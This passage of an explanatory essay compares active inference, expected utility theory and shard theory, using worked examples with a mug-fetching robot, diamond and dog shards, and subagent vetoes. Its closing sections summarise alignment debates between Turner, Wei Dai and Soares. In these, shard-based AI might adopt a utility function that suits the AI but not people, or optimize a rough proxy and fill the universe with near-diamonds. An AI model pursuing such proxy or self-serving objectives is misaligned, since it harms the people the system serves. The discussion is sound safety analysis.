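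The definitions give different results here because they turn rewards into preferences differently. If we apply the exponential rule to observations, the sight of the covered coin gets one share of preference, and heads and tails each get a share reduced by the penalty for looking. If we apply the rule to states, "covered and heads" and "covered and tails" get a share each, so the covered coin has two shares instead of one. Doubling a probability adds ln 2 (0.693) to its logarithm, which is the same amount the agent would have gained by looking.

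*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) analyses such differences in general by examining whether four formulations of expected free energy, which the literature often treats as interchangeable, follow from a single definition. All four follow from defining it as risk over observations plus ambiguity, provided that the preference model connects states with observations in the same way as the agent's model of the world. However, nobody has yet rigorously justified this definition. The definition as risk over states plus ambiguity has a rigorous justification, but only two of the four formulations follow from it, and neither is the one with information gain.

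The condition on the preference model also limits what an agent can prefer. The robot's camera is right 85% of the time, so even if the robot prefers with certainty that the mug is in the kitchen, the camera will indicate the kitchen only that often. A preference distribution that gives this indication a probability of 0.9 is therefore inconsistent with the camera's accuracy. With a perfect camera, the robot could have any preference over what the camera shows. In utility theory, an agent may assign any utility to what its camera shows, however accurate the camera is.

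The choice of definition also matters for the second T-maze. Da Costa and colleagues define expected free energy there as risk over states plus ambiguity, and say the agent goes to the cue because this reduces both ambiguity and the danger of a loss. By their definitions, though, ambiguity is zero everywhere in the maze, because the agent's location and the reward's location together determine what the agent observes. The risk is the same for all four first moves, because a gain of $1,000 and a loss of $1,000 cancel out on average. If the second move may depend on the first observation, staying in the middle becomes worse than going to the cue or either arm, but those three moves remain tied, as they are for a risk-neutral reward maximizer.

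## Does a preference mean the same thing in active inference as in utility theory?

Suppose two robots fetch the mug by the same route, one by maximizing expected utility and the other by active inference. An engineer can look up the first robot's estimated probability of success and the utility it assigns to getting the mug, and can change either number without changing the other. The second robot represents both its expectation of success and its preference for the mug as probabilities, so the two are easy to confuse.

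### A goal stored as a prediction

The active inference robot's preference distribution gives 0.9 to a gripper with the mug in it. Millidge and colleagues write such a distribution into the generative model itself, as a prior over observations. For a plan π, the model is then

P(o, s | π) = P(s | o, π) · C(o)

where C is the preference distribution. Take the plan of entering the kitchen. The robot will end up with the mug only if the mug is in the kitchen, so this model gives the mug a probability of 0.9 of being there. For the plan of entering the study, the same model gives it 0.9 of being in the study. The correct figure is one half in both cases. If an engineer makes the robot want the mug more, by raising 0.9 to 0.99, the model also becomes more confident about where the mug is. It seems to expect what the robot merely wants.

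Millidge and colleagues describe this as losing a degree of freedom, meaning that one fewer thing can be set independently. Control as inference avoids the loss because its separate variable for reward allows an unbiased forecast. They don't present the loss as a mistake. It fits the philosophical view that perception and action form one continuous loop, while the separation in control as inference fits the usual view in machine learning that perception should be accurate and planning comes afterwards.

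The robot has another distribution, Q, which gives each room a probability of one half, so it does not act on the false forecast. When it scores a plan, it predicts its observations with Q and compares them with C. A working agent therefore needs both distributions, and much of the dispute about desire is about how to describe C.

Even with the two kept apart, a preference of 0.9 for holding the mug is not quite a utility. Suppose the robot can see everything relevant and has a steady gripper that always holds the mug and a worn one that drops it one time in ten. The expected free energy is then the divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes. It is ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, for the steady gripper and zero for the worn one, whose outcomes match the preferences exactly. The robot therefore uses the worn gripper, whereas an expected utility maximizer that prefers having the mug would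 use the steady one. At a finite inverse temperature, a preference works partly as a target frequency, and this stops mattering only as the target approaches 1.

### Why not sit in the dark?

Philosophers usually discuss these questions under predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain's basic task is to reduce the error in its predictions. Active inference is its account of action. The best-known objection is the dark room problem: if an agent wants only to avoid surprise, it should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Suppose the agent's model gives darkness a probability of 0.99 while it sits in the room. Seeing darkness then has a surprise of about 0.01 nats. Outdoors, where a hundred sights are equally likely, seeing any one of them has a surprise of about 4.6 nats.

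Hunger does not obviously drive the agent out of the dark room. The philosopher Colin Klein pointed out in 2018 that someone lying in the dark could accurately predict the course of their hunger, including their death from it. Curiosity is a better answer, since exploring now may improve predictions later, but it does not obviously explain why people ride rollercoasters or read poems they already know.

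Friston replies that the objection uses the wrong model. An animal has predictions about itself as well as its surroundings, and "we do not expect to occupy dark rooms". If its model gives darkness a probability of only 0.01, the animal gets 4.6 nats of surprise each time it observes the dark room, and it can reduce this by leaving. Evolution could have built in such a prediction and made it resistant to evidence.

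Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), accept that this gets the agent out of the room, but worry that it could explain any behaviour at all. They compare it with B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. When Noam Chomsky objected that people talk to themselves without any reward, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that this was either false or so elastic that it explained nothing. Sun and Firestone think the same applies here. Either we don't have all these predictions about ourselves, or the account is so elastic that it can explain dancing by a prediction that we won't stand still, and giving to charity by a prediction that we will do good deeds.

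Two groups replied in the same year. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, argue that the predictions are optimistic in a principled way. A body keeps predicting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine, and the resulting error drives the search for food. Some of these predictions are innate and have high precision, meaning the brain weights them heavily against contrary evidence. Others acquire precision through habit or from other people. In a hunger striker, a political expectation temporarily outweighs the bodily ones. *Controlled Optimism* adds that ordinary explanations are often circular too, as when we say someone gave to charity because they wanted to be charitable.

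Seth, Millidge and colleagues reply in *Curious Inferences* that an agent minimizing expected free energy over a long future will accept some surprise now to reduce its uncertainty, so it leaves the dark room to explore. They grant that this may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail. They see the free energy principle as a framework for generating hypotheses, and think only the hypotheses need to be testable.

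### Are optimistic predictions just desires?

In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone add a drip and a thermostat to the dark room so that every bodily prediction comes true, and they doubt that you would stay even then. Optimistic predictions would have to cover friends and hikes as well as blood sugar, and what counts as optimistic depends on the person. One person might optimistically predict a feast, while an ascetic might predict a day of solitary meditation. We can tell that these predictions are optimistic only because we already know what each person wants, so Sun and Firestone object that the theory covertly reintroduces desires. They add that evolution can't define optimism either, because people such as the ascetic do not simply follow their evolved drives.

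This seems right as a point about information. Taking logarithms turns a preference distribution into rewards, so a theorist who has written down the ascetic's optimistic priors has also written down her utilities. But the charge of triviality applies to both sides, because we can find a utility function for any behaviour. Both kinds of theorist have to get their numbers from somewhere other than the behaviour they want to explain. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that their theory makes definite predictions once someone has specified an organism's body, niche and initial expectations. That is a fair answer for a bacterium, but less so for a person who loves hiking, because that person's initial expectations are most of what we wanted to know.

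Sun and Firestone's other argument is stronger because it does not depend on where the numbers come from. Suppose you predict that you will drink too much on an evening out, so you leave most of your cash at home to prevent it. If people act to make their predictions come true, this prediction should lead you to drink too much, not to guard against it.

We can put numbers on the case. You think you will drink too much with probability 0.8 if you take the cash and 0.3 if you leave it. Your preference distribution gives drinking too much 0.1. These are the divergences for each plan, in nats, first from that preference and then from the prediction of 0.8 that you started with:

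| Plan | Divergence from a preference of 0.1 | Divergence from a prediction of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the cash | 1.36 | 0 |
| Leave the cash at home | 0.15 | 0.58 |

With a separate preference distribution, you leave the cash at home, as people do, but if a single distribution has to serve as both forecast and goal, you take the cash with you. So expected free energy can handle pessimism, but only by giving up the claim that one kind of prediction can fill both roles.

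*Predictive Processing*, an unpublished letter on the same exchange (Klein, 2020), questions whether it would be practical for a brain to run on prediction errors. Suppose you open your front door and find an elephant in the living room. If the error signal indicates only that your guess was wrong, you will need many guesses to reach "elephant". If it describes the whole difference between your guess and the scene, it is as long as a description of the elephant, and the brain might as well have sent that. Motivation often has to work fast, for example when a lion is approaching. Klein accepts that some local models of this kind succeed, such as those of motor control, but he argues that capturing behaviour exactly does not show that a theory has found the mechanism. A behavioural translation of desires into predictions would therefore not answer his objection.

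### The tasks in *The utilitarian brain*

A paper in the journal *Cortex* makes the case for utility from everyday decisions. Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues (2023), in *The utilitarian brain*, argue that the free energy principle cannot explain three kinds of task without an independent notion of utility:

- **Diagnostic tasks**, which reason from an effect to its cause. A cancer test should miss as few cancers as possible, even at the price of false alarms, because a missed cancer can kill and a false alarm leads only to more tests. Researchers testing a hypothesis do the opposite, and usually tolerate a 20% chance of missing a real effect but only a 5% chance of a false one.
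- **Predictive tasks**, which reason from an action to its effects. People have died for political causes they knew to be hopeless, and students revise for exams they expect to fail.
- **Bandit tasks**, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options it only partly understands. One restaurant is familiar and decent, and a new one is equally likely to be great or terrible. Going to the new one provides information, while going to the familiar one avoids a prediction error, and the principle does not say which matters more.

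These cases are good objections to the two theories Hemmatian and colleagues had in mind. The first, which Friston proposed in 2010, is that valuable states are just the expected ones. If one sample in a hundred contains cancer, a test that always reports "healthy" is right 99% of the time, but it is useless because it never detects cancer. The second, which Samuel Gershman discusses, treats reward as information gain. It implies that you should walk up to a large animal in the dark to find out whether it is a deer or a leopard.

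Hemmatian and colleagues explicitly exclude models that take a preference distribution as a basic input. In those models, the preference distribution can determine which restaurant the agent chooses, just as a utility function would. Suppose the preferences are 0.6 for a great meal, 0.3 for a decent one and 0.1 for a terrible one. The familiar restaurant has a G of 1.20. The new one scores 1.41 on preferences, but the meal will also reveal which kind of restaurant it is. That information is worth 0.69 nats, which lowers the restaurant's G to 0.71, so the agent tries it. If the agent minds terrible food more, with preferences of 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01, G is 0.94 for the familiar restaurant and 1.86 for the new one, so the agent chooses the familiar one.

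Hemmatian and colleagues propose to keep both ingredients. In their model, the value of an action a is

w₁ (E[U] − U₀) − w₂ D[P(y | a) ‖ P(y)]

where y is the outcome, U₀ is the utility of the present situation, and P(y) is what the agent expected before considering the action. The weights w₁ and w₂ depend on the context, and researchers would have to estimate them from data. The paper argues from examples and reports no new experiment.

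The formula differs less from active inference than it appears to. In any one context, if both weights are positive, it ranks actions as the bounded utility maximizer does, with P(y) as the default and w₁/w₂ as β. It therefore has the same form as the risk term of active inference, although it was supposed to show that utility is irreducible. The preference distribution in that term combines what the agent expected with what it wants. The two can be told apart only because the weights can change between contexts, or because a researcher can measure P(y) separately.

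### Does desire disappear?

People ordinarily explain an action by a belief and a desire together. For example, you drink from a glass because you are thirsty and believe it contains water. Philosophers call this practice folk psychology. The view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act is called Humean, after David Hume. A belief that does not match the world should change, whereas an unfulfilled desire gives the agent a reason to change the world.

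Clark argues in *Beyond desire?* (2019) that predictive processing does not need to separate beliefs from desires. In his account, desires are "webs of prior 'beliefs'", so a single construct plays both roles. Your desire for water is a prediction of what you would observe if you drank, and the brain reduces the resulting error by making you drink. Van de Cruys and colleagues likewise see no essential difference between goals and beliefs. In their example, a child who sees herself as brilliant at mathematics treats this as a goal, but revises it like any other belief when she discovers that she is not very good at it.

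Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), object that one state cannot represent both where your hand is and where you want it to be. Suppose your hand is 30 cm from a mug and your brain predicts that it is already there. The brain estimates the hand's position by averaging the prediction and the sensory evidence, each weighted by its precision. If the prediction has nine times the weight, the estimate is 27 cm too close to the mug. If the sensory evidence has nine times the weight, the estimate is only 3 cm too close, but the prediction has then been mostly corrected and little remains of it to move the arm. Predictive processing accounts adopt the first option, in which the brain gives its senses less weight during a movement. Yet people can watch their reaching movements and correct them when something pushes the hand off course.

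Yon and colleagues also cite addiction, in which people can feel compelled to take a drug they expect no pleasure from, and obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. The evidence from reaching counts against the view that beliefs and desires are a single kind of state at every level of the brain, but Yon and colleagues acknowledge that some levels may not separate them.

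*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) argues that the newer form of active inference never got rid of desires. The paper separates two theories that writers on predictive processing often treat as one. The older theory explains action by optimistic predictions that resist revision. It has trouble explaining how people learn what is worth doing. Klein's example is someone who acts on the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" and then learns that the water is contaminated. If she cannot revise the prediction, she will drink the water. If she revises it like an ordinary belief, a long thirst would count as evidence against it, and she might stop trying to drink at all.

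The newer theory, which Friston and others introduced in 2015, scores plans by expected free energy. In its standard form, an array called A stores how likely each observation is in each state, B stores how actions change the state, and C stores the preferred outcomes. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red but lives in an entirely blue world. A changes as the agent explores and learns to expect blue, but C does not, so the agent still prefers red. So the agent effectively has both beliefs and desires. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston write in their textbook that the theory replaces value with prior belief, but by "belief" they mean only a probability distribution. Calling a preference a belief in this sense does not settle whether it should change to fit the world or the agent should change the world to fit it.

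*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) gives four agents different preference distributions in the same grid world. The preference distribution is not part of the paper's definition of the generative model. It enters through expected free energy, which determines how probable each plan is before the agent considers its evidence. This leaves one overlap between believing and wanting, since such an agent expects itself to follow good plans without expecting the world to be good.

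The separation between belief and desire depends on how the agent learns its preferences. In some of the models by Sajid and colleagues, agents come to prefer outcomes that they discover they can bring about. Such an agent could end up preferring blue if it spent long enough in a blue world. A Humean can describe this as a change of desire caused by experience, but the desire now tracks the evidence much as a belief does.

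Folk psychology might also survive even if the brain has no separate states for beliefs and desires. *Folk psychology and the Bayesian brain* distinguishes the theory that people have beliefs and desires from the broader ways people talk about minds. An argument about A, B and C applies mainly to the theory.

### A utility theory without a sharp split

The contrast so far has assumed that utility theory keeps beliefs and desires strictly apart. One well-known version does not. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave every proposition both a probability P and a desirability V, which is roughly how welcome the news would be that the proposition is true. This includes propositions about the agent's own actions. If A and B cannot both be true,

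V(A or B) = [P(A) V(A) + P(B) V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out what an agent's preferences between propositions must be like for such a P and V to exist. The result is now called the Jeffrey-Bolker framework. Its preferences do not generally fix the probabilities. If P and V represent an agent's preferences, so do

P′(A) = P(A) [cV(A) + d]

V′(A) = [aV(A) + b] / [cV(A) + d]

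provided that ad − bc is positive, that cV(A) + d is positive for every possible A, and that it equals 1 for a proposition that is certain to be true. The last condition makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose our robot will come back with the mug, the glass or nothing. Setting a = 1.5, b = 0, c = 0.25 and d = 0.5 gives a second account of the same robot:

| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
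|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0.25 | 4 | 0.375 | 4 |
| Mug or glass | 0.75 | 2.67 | 0.875 | 3.43 |
| Glass | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Mug or nothing | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Glass or nothing | 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.625 | 2.4 |
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |

Both accounts rank the six propositions in the same order, with the same tie. In the first, the robot thinks the mug and nothing are equally likely, and it values the glass half as much as the mug. In the second, it thinks the mug is three times as likely as nothing, and it values the glass three quarters as much as the mug. Someone who knew only the robot's preferences could not tell which account was right.

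This supports active inference on one point. Preferences alone do not always uniquely separate what an agent expects from what it wants, so rational choice can't require them to. It is also not strange for a decision theory to assign probabilities to the agent's own actions.

This freedom has limits, since every transformation of this kind leaves the probability of the glass at one half and that of the mug below one half. If desirabilities have no upper or lower bound, c must be zero and the probabilities are fixed. An observer can also use outside evidence to decide between the two accounts. The von Neumann-Morgenstern method measures the glass against a lottery whose probabilities are already known, which would rule out at least one of them. An engineer could read A, B and C directly from an agent like the one in the blue world.

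The framework does not show that desires are beliefs either. Every account in it has two functions, P and V, and P alone does not rank anything. The exponential rule that turns rewards into a preference distribution is not one of Jeffrey's transformations, and some active inference agents do not fit his framework at all. The robot with the two grippers is an example. When it uses the worn gripper, it may hold the mug or drop it. If it cares only about having the mug, the desirability of using the worn gripper must therefore lie between those of having the mug and not having it. The steady gripper always delivers the mug, so it is the better choice for every P and V that favour having the mug. But with a preference of 0.9 for having the mug, the active inference robot chooses the worn gripper.

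## Can a set of shards be rewritten as one utility function?

A utility function and a preference distribution both stay the same when the agent walks into another room. Shards are harder to translate, because a change of surroundings changes which of them influence the decision. Shard theory has no agreed equation for this, so we have to choose one. In the simplest version, every shard scores the options, and the agent adds up the scores using weights that depend on the context:

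V(x | c) = Σ wᵢ(c) · uᵢ(x)

Here uᵢ(x) is shard i's score for option x, and wᵢ(c) is that shard's weight in context c. A weight of zero means the shard is inactive. The agent takes the option with the highest V.

If the context never changes, V is already a utility function. The same is true if all the weights change by the same factor, since this doesn't change the ranking. Translating a utility function into shards is also easy, because we can treat it as a single shard with a weight of 1 in every context. Translating shards into one utility function becomes difficult when their weights change relative to one another.

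### A diamond, a dog and two rooms

Suppose an agent has a diamond shard and a dog shard and can hold only one thing at a time. The diamond shard has a weight of 1 in room 1 and 0 in room 2, and the dog shard has the opposite weights. Each shard scores 1 for the thing it favours and 0 for the other, minus any money the agent pays. A trader in each room charges 0.1 to swap a diamond for a dog or a dog for a diamond.

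The agent starts in room 1 with the diamond and walks to room 2. There the dog shard scores the swap at 0.9 and keeping the diamond at 0, so the agent pays and takes the dog. When the agent returns to room 1, the diamond shard scores the reverse swap at 0.9, and the agent pays again. It now has the diamond it started with and 0.2 less money.

No utility function over holdings and money fits these choices if the agent prefers more money to less. The swap in room 2 would mean that the agent prefers the dog with 0.1 less money to the diamond. The swap in room 1 would mean that it prefers the diamond with 0.2 less money to the dog with 0.1 less. By Transitivity, the agent would then prefer the diamond with 0.2 less money to the same diamond without that loss.

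A utility function over pairs of holding and room does fit:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 |

Once the money paid is subtracted, the table predicts every swap. The table also makes the agent look less foolish. A person might pay to have skis in the mountains and a surfboard at the beach, and nobody would say they had been cheated.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) applies the same device to a different trader, who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. These choices are consistent if the trader values a banana more at time 1, a carrot more at time 2 and an apple more at time 3. As Bales notes, this device can fit any behaviour, like the function that rewards an agent for doing whatever it does. The table above is more informative than a list of moments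 because the agent it describes can return to a room. If that agent kept the dog on its next visit to room 1, at the same price, the table would be wrong.

### Buying the dog in advance

The zero for the dog in room 1 could mean that the agent sees no value in having a dog there, or that it has a shard that values dogs everywhere but cannot affect decisions in room 1. CHAI's definition of shards as influences on decision-making suggests the second reading. The swaps are the same in either case, but the agent's plans may differ.

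Suppose the agent is in room 1 with the diamond and is about to make one visit to room 2. The trader offers it the dog in advance: if it pays 0.05 now, the swap in room 2 will be free. The trader also sells a lock, again for 0.05, which would keep the diamond in the agent's hands for the whole trip. The agent can buy one of these or neither. Here is how three different agents score the options:

| Agent in room 1 | Buy nothing | Buy the dog in advance | Buy the lock |
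|---|---|---|---|
| Planner using the table of holdings and rooms | 1.9 | 1.95 | 0.95 |
| Shard agent that scores only what it holds now | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Shard agent that scores the whole trip, with only the diamond shard active | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.95 |

The planner will want the dog once it is in room 2, so it buys the dog in advance and saves 0.05. The shard agent that scores only the present doesn't buy in advance, because its dog shard is inactive and its diamond shard registers only the 0.05 loss. It then walks into room 2 and pays 0.1 for the swap. So the table of holdings and rooms fitted every swap but wrongly predicts this agent's response to the advance offer.

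Giving the shards the ability to plan makes the agent act more like the planner. The last agent in the table predicts that it will swap in room 2 whatever it does now. If the only offer is to buy the dog in advance, it accepts, because it will lose the diamond either way and buying early saves money. But the two agents still differ over the lock. The diamond shard favours the lock because the agent would then hold the diamond in both rooms, while the planner would refuse it even if it were free. Once in room 2, the locked-in shard agent would pay up to 0.9 to have the lock removed.

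The difference lies in which weights the agent uses for the future. If xₜ is what the agent holds at time t and cₜ is the room it is in, the planner and the last shard agent maximize, respectively,

Σ V(xₜ | cₜ) and Σ V(xₜ | c now)

where both sums run over the whole trip. The first expression is one utility function over trips. The second is a different utility function in each room. A shard agent therefore has an objective translation into a single utility function of this kind if it scores each future situation with the weights that its shards will have there.

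Real shards might work like that. Pope, Turner and colleagues describe a baby who has learned to grab juice it sees. Sometimes the baby happens to turn around, finds juice behind it and drinks. After enough of these episodes, believing there is juice out of sight is enough to make the baby turn. In the same way, thinking about the dog in room 2 might activate the dog shard while the agent is still in room 1. But thinking about something may activate a shard less strongly than encountering it, and the diamond shard may stay fully active while the agent thinks. If both shards score the whole trip, the agent still buys the lock unless the dog shard has the greater weight.

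A shard agent that chooses exactly as the planner does can still have different parts. If an engineer halves the dog shard's score for dogs, the dog becomes less attractive in every room where that shard has any weight. In a machine that stores a separate utility for each pair of holding and room, the engineer would have to change many entries to get the same result. Conversely, there may be no way to change the shard agent that matches lowering the single entry for a dog in room 7, because reducing the dog shard's weight in that room would also change how the agent treats puppies and leads there. A mechanism translation would have to account for both kinds of change.

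### Subagents that can say no

A weighted sum always produces a winner. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has studied systems that do not. In his model, each part is a subagent with its own utility function, and the whole system accepts a trade only if no subagent objects. Suppose one subagent counts diamonds and another counts dogs, and consider three bundles:

- **A:** 3 diamonds and 1 dog
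- **B:** 1 diamond and 3 dogs
- **B+:** 1 diamond and 4 dogs

The diamond subagent vetoes trading A for B, and the dog subagent vetoes trading B for A. The system also refuses to trade A for B+, which is B with an extra dog, because the diamond subagent gets nothing from the extra dog. So the system isn't indifferent between A and B, since an indifferent agent would trade A for any improvement on B.

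No single utility function over bundles represents these preferences. The agent refuses B+ when it has A, so U(A) must be at least U(B+). It accepts an extra dog when it has B, so U(B+) must be greater than U(B). It refuses A when it has B, so U(B) must be at least U(A). Together these imply that U(A) is greater than itself, which is impossible.

The system violates Completeness because it neither prefers A or B nor is indifferent between them. We can represent it with two utility functions, counting one bundle as better than another only if at least one function ranks it higher and neither ranks it lower. In 1962, the mathematician Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without Completeness, in which the utility function is no longer unique. Each of his functions ranks a better option above a worse one, but it also ranks pairs that the agent does not, such as A and B.

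Unlike the agent in the two rooms, this system can't end up back where it started with less money, because every trade it accepts makes at least one subagent better off and none worse off.

Wentworth thinks many real systems are like this. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disputes how widely the point applies, and presents their disagreement in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Soares wrote the dialogue in his own words, but Wentworth said it did not importantly misrepresent his views.

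Their main example is a market in which Alice cares more about peppers and Bob cares more about mushrooms. Suppose the market holds 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, nearly all owned by Alice, and someone offers it 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. With the utilities given in the dialogue, Alice accepts. If Bob owned the same stock, he would refuse. An observer who knew only the total stock would see the market accept the trade in one case and refuse it in the other.

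Soares replies that the observer is looking at the wrong outcomes. The market may have preferences over who owns what, just as the agent in the two rooms has consistent preferences once we take the room into account. Wentworth answers that this does not restore a utility function. Consider two trades:

- Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms.
- Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms.

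Alice vetoes one offer and Bob vetoes the other, though accepting both would have left Alice 2 peppers better off and Bob no worse off. The market avoids guaranteed losses, but unlike a utility maximizer, it also passes up guaranteed gains.

According to Soares, capable participants would accept both trades, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper. If they could not make side payments, they could still agree on a policy in advance. Suppose a fair coin determines whether the market is offered a trade that gives Alice a million dollars and costs Bob one dollar, or the same trade with the names reversed. Alice and Bob would both expect to gain by agreeing before the flip to accept either trade. Wentworth concedes some of this but points out that body parts such as the pancreas and the thalamus will not make side deals. Soares accepts that many existing systems are better at avoiding certain losses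 than at taking certain gains.

Which model fits shards better depends largely on whether they can make deals. Pope and Turner estimated that most shards are optimizers only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat is one, and a thermostat can't make deals. Such simple shards fit the weighted sum better than Wentworth's veto model, which becomes more plausible for shards sophisticated enough to negotiate, if large networks contain any.

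### What would a deal between shards look like?

Wentworth also points out in the dialogue that we can't simply add the diamond subagent's utility to the dog subagent's, because the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. Soares agrees that the utility functions alone don't determine a deal. He suggests adding information about what each participant considers fair, for example that each should end up halfway between its best and worst result.

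If the two shards have to share one agent that can hold only one thing, a fair coin toss can decide between them. Each shard scores 1 if its option is chosen and 0 otherwise, so the toss gives each an expected score of 0.5. The rule John Nash proposed in 1950, which is to maximize the product of the participants' expected gains, also selects the coin toss. The product is 1 × 0 = 0 for the diamond, 0 × 1 = 0 for the dog, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the coin toss. Changing the unit of either utility does not change which option has the largest product.

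An agent that decided everything in this way would not be an expected utility maximizer. It would rank the coin toss above both of its prizes, which violates Independence, as the active inference robot did when it preferred a random shelf to either shelf. If the shards instead negotiate only once and agree on permanent weights, the agent from then on maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, which is a utility function. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if the parts and the whole all satisfy the vNM axioms, and the whole respects every preference on which the parts agree, then the utility of the whole must be a weighted sum of the utilities of the parts. His theorem does not determine the weights.

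### Do coherence arguments force the shards to merge?

The agent in the two rooms loses 0.2 on every round trip, and the system with vetoes passes up certain gains. If the coherence argument that Shah criticized is right, advanced AI will have neither weakness. It assumes that any agent that violates the vNM axioms will accept some series of trades sure to leave it worse off, and that developers and competition will eliminate such agents.

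The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem, including the vNM theorem, shows that an agent that breaks the axioms will lose out. His main target is Completeness. Suppose an agent with bundle A is willing to make any trade that its preferences do not rule out. It might swap A for B, which it can't compare with A, and then swap B for 2 diamonds and 1 dog, which it can't compare with B either. That last bundle is A minus one diamond, so the agent has lost a diamond for nothing. Thornley's solution is that the agent should never choose an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule refuses the last swap and keeps its incomplete preferences.

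Bales suspects that the argument for Completeness works if we only want to model behaviour, although he doesn't defend this at length. He thinks the coherence argument first fails at Continuity. Suppose an agent would give up a penny to avoid any risk of a terrible outcome, however small the risk. This agent violates Continuity, and its choices may seem extreme, but it hasn't suffered a certain loss, because giving up the penny slightly reduced its risk. As far as Bales knows, nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss to every agent that violates this axiom.

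Bales also doubts that capable agents will avoid all exploitation. Companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards vote by majority, which can produce cyclic preferences. On a board of three, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X. Such a board resembles a set of shards in which a different coalition wins in each context. If cycles were ruinous in practice, we would expect companies to have replaced majority voting. The comparison is only suggestive, as Bales says, but it shows that a successful organization need not satisfy Transitivity.

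Bales gives several reasons why this might be so. An exploitable preference is harmless unless someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and is able to. Someone who wants to exploit an agent can often lie to it or threaten it, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against either. The effort developers put into making an agent consistent could have gone into making it better at its job. Exact expected utility maximization is also computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail, though approximations may not be.

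Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, rejects the Independence axiom. He thinks arguments for it assume that once an agent has seen how a coin landed, it stops caring about what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. The deal between Alice and Bob shows why an agent might keep caring. After the coin toss, one of them has to give up a dollar and get nothing in return, and will do so only out of loyalty to an agreement that was good for both of them beforehand.

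Bales still accepts a weaker claim, similar to Grace's, that the threat of exploitation will push advanced AI towards behaving more like an expected utility maximizer, especially in situations that it often meets and where others might exploit it. If the agent in the two rooms cares about dogs only in room 2, its round trips waste nothing, so there is nothing to correct. But when it refuses to buy the dog in advance, it pays 0.1 instead of 0.05 and ends up with the same things in the same rooms. Both shards would score the whole trip lower, which gives the agent, or whoever trains it, a reason to change.

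One critic of shard theory adds that context-dependent influences don't necessarily make an agent inconsistent. Training might reinforce a habit of checking for wasted resources, and this habit would itself be a shard. If it were active in every context, it could keep the other shards from working against one another.

### Would shards settle on a utility function?

Turner accepts a version of this conclusion. In February 2024 he published *Dreams of AI alignment*, an essay on how words such as "reward", "goal" and "utility" mislead AI researchers. In the comments, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked whether an agent made of shards would eventually become something like an expected utility maximizer, either because the shards worked out a compromise or because one coalition overpowered the rest. Turner replied that he expected many shard-based minds to end up as expected utility maximizers,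 but considered this a rather mild claim.

His example was an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. Its dog shard makes it daydream about dogs while it works, so it gets less done and ends up with fewer of both. If the agent can modify itself, both shards have a reason to support a procedure that avoids such interference.

We can put numbers on this with the two rooms. Suppose the agent makes 20 visits, alternating between the rooms and starting in room 1 with the diamond. It swaps 19 times, pays 1.9 and holds each thing for ten visits. It could instead keep the diamond for ten visits, swap once and keep the dog for the other ten, at a price of 0.1. If each shard cares only about how long the agent holds its favourite thing, both do just as well and the agent saves 1.8. (A dog shard that cares only about dogs in room 2 would object, because half of the visits with the dog would now be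 in room 1.)

Turner calls the claim mild because the agent has shards before it has a utility function. It adopts the utility function because the shards expect it to help. In the essay, he describes utility as an internal unit for making decisions, which the agent creates after dealing with the inefficiencies it expects to run into. The shards would therefore reject any utility function whose results they could see were bad. For example, they would not agree to fill the universe with tiny things that barely qualify as dogs and diamonds. Turner also thinks such an agent would first become consistent in the situations it expects to meet, and would not spend much computation on strange ones.

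Wei Dai did not find this reassuring. Individual shards may not be very clever, so they might choose a bad utility function by mistake. They might also choose one that suits the AI but not people. Competition with other AI systems might force an agent to become an optimizer before its shards have worked out a good compromise. These objections are about safety and do not undermine the prediction of convergence. If anything, competition is another reason to expect it.

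Earlier in the same discussion, Turner denied that real AI systems will eventually have the internal structure that classic alignment theory assumes. This is compatible with his answer to Wei Dai, because an agent can come to rank its options as a utility maximizer would while still computing the ranking with many separate parts.

Soares disputed an earlier version of Turner's argument in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. Turner had suggested training an AI around diamonds so that it would acquire a diamond shard and still want diamonds after reflection. Soares expected the shards to correlate only roughly with what the trainers had in mind, so that optimizing for them would fill the universe with something other than diamonds. Turner replied that an agent that chooses plans by how many diamonds they produce would not adopt a utility function that produces none.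 He granted that this could go wrong in several ways and assumed that the diamond shard would be strong when the agent made its choice.

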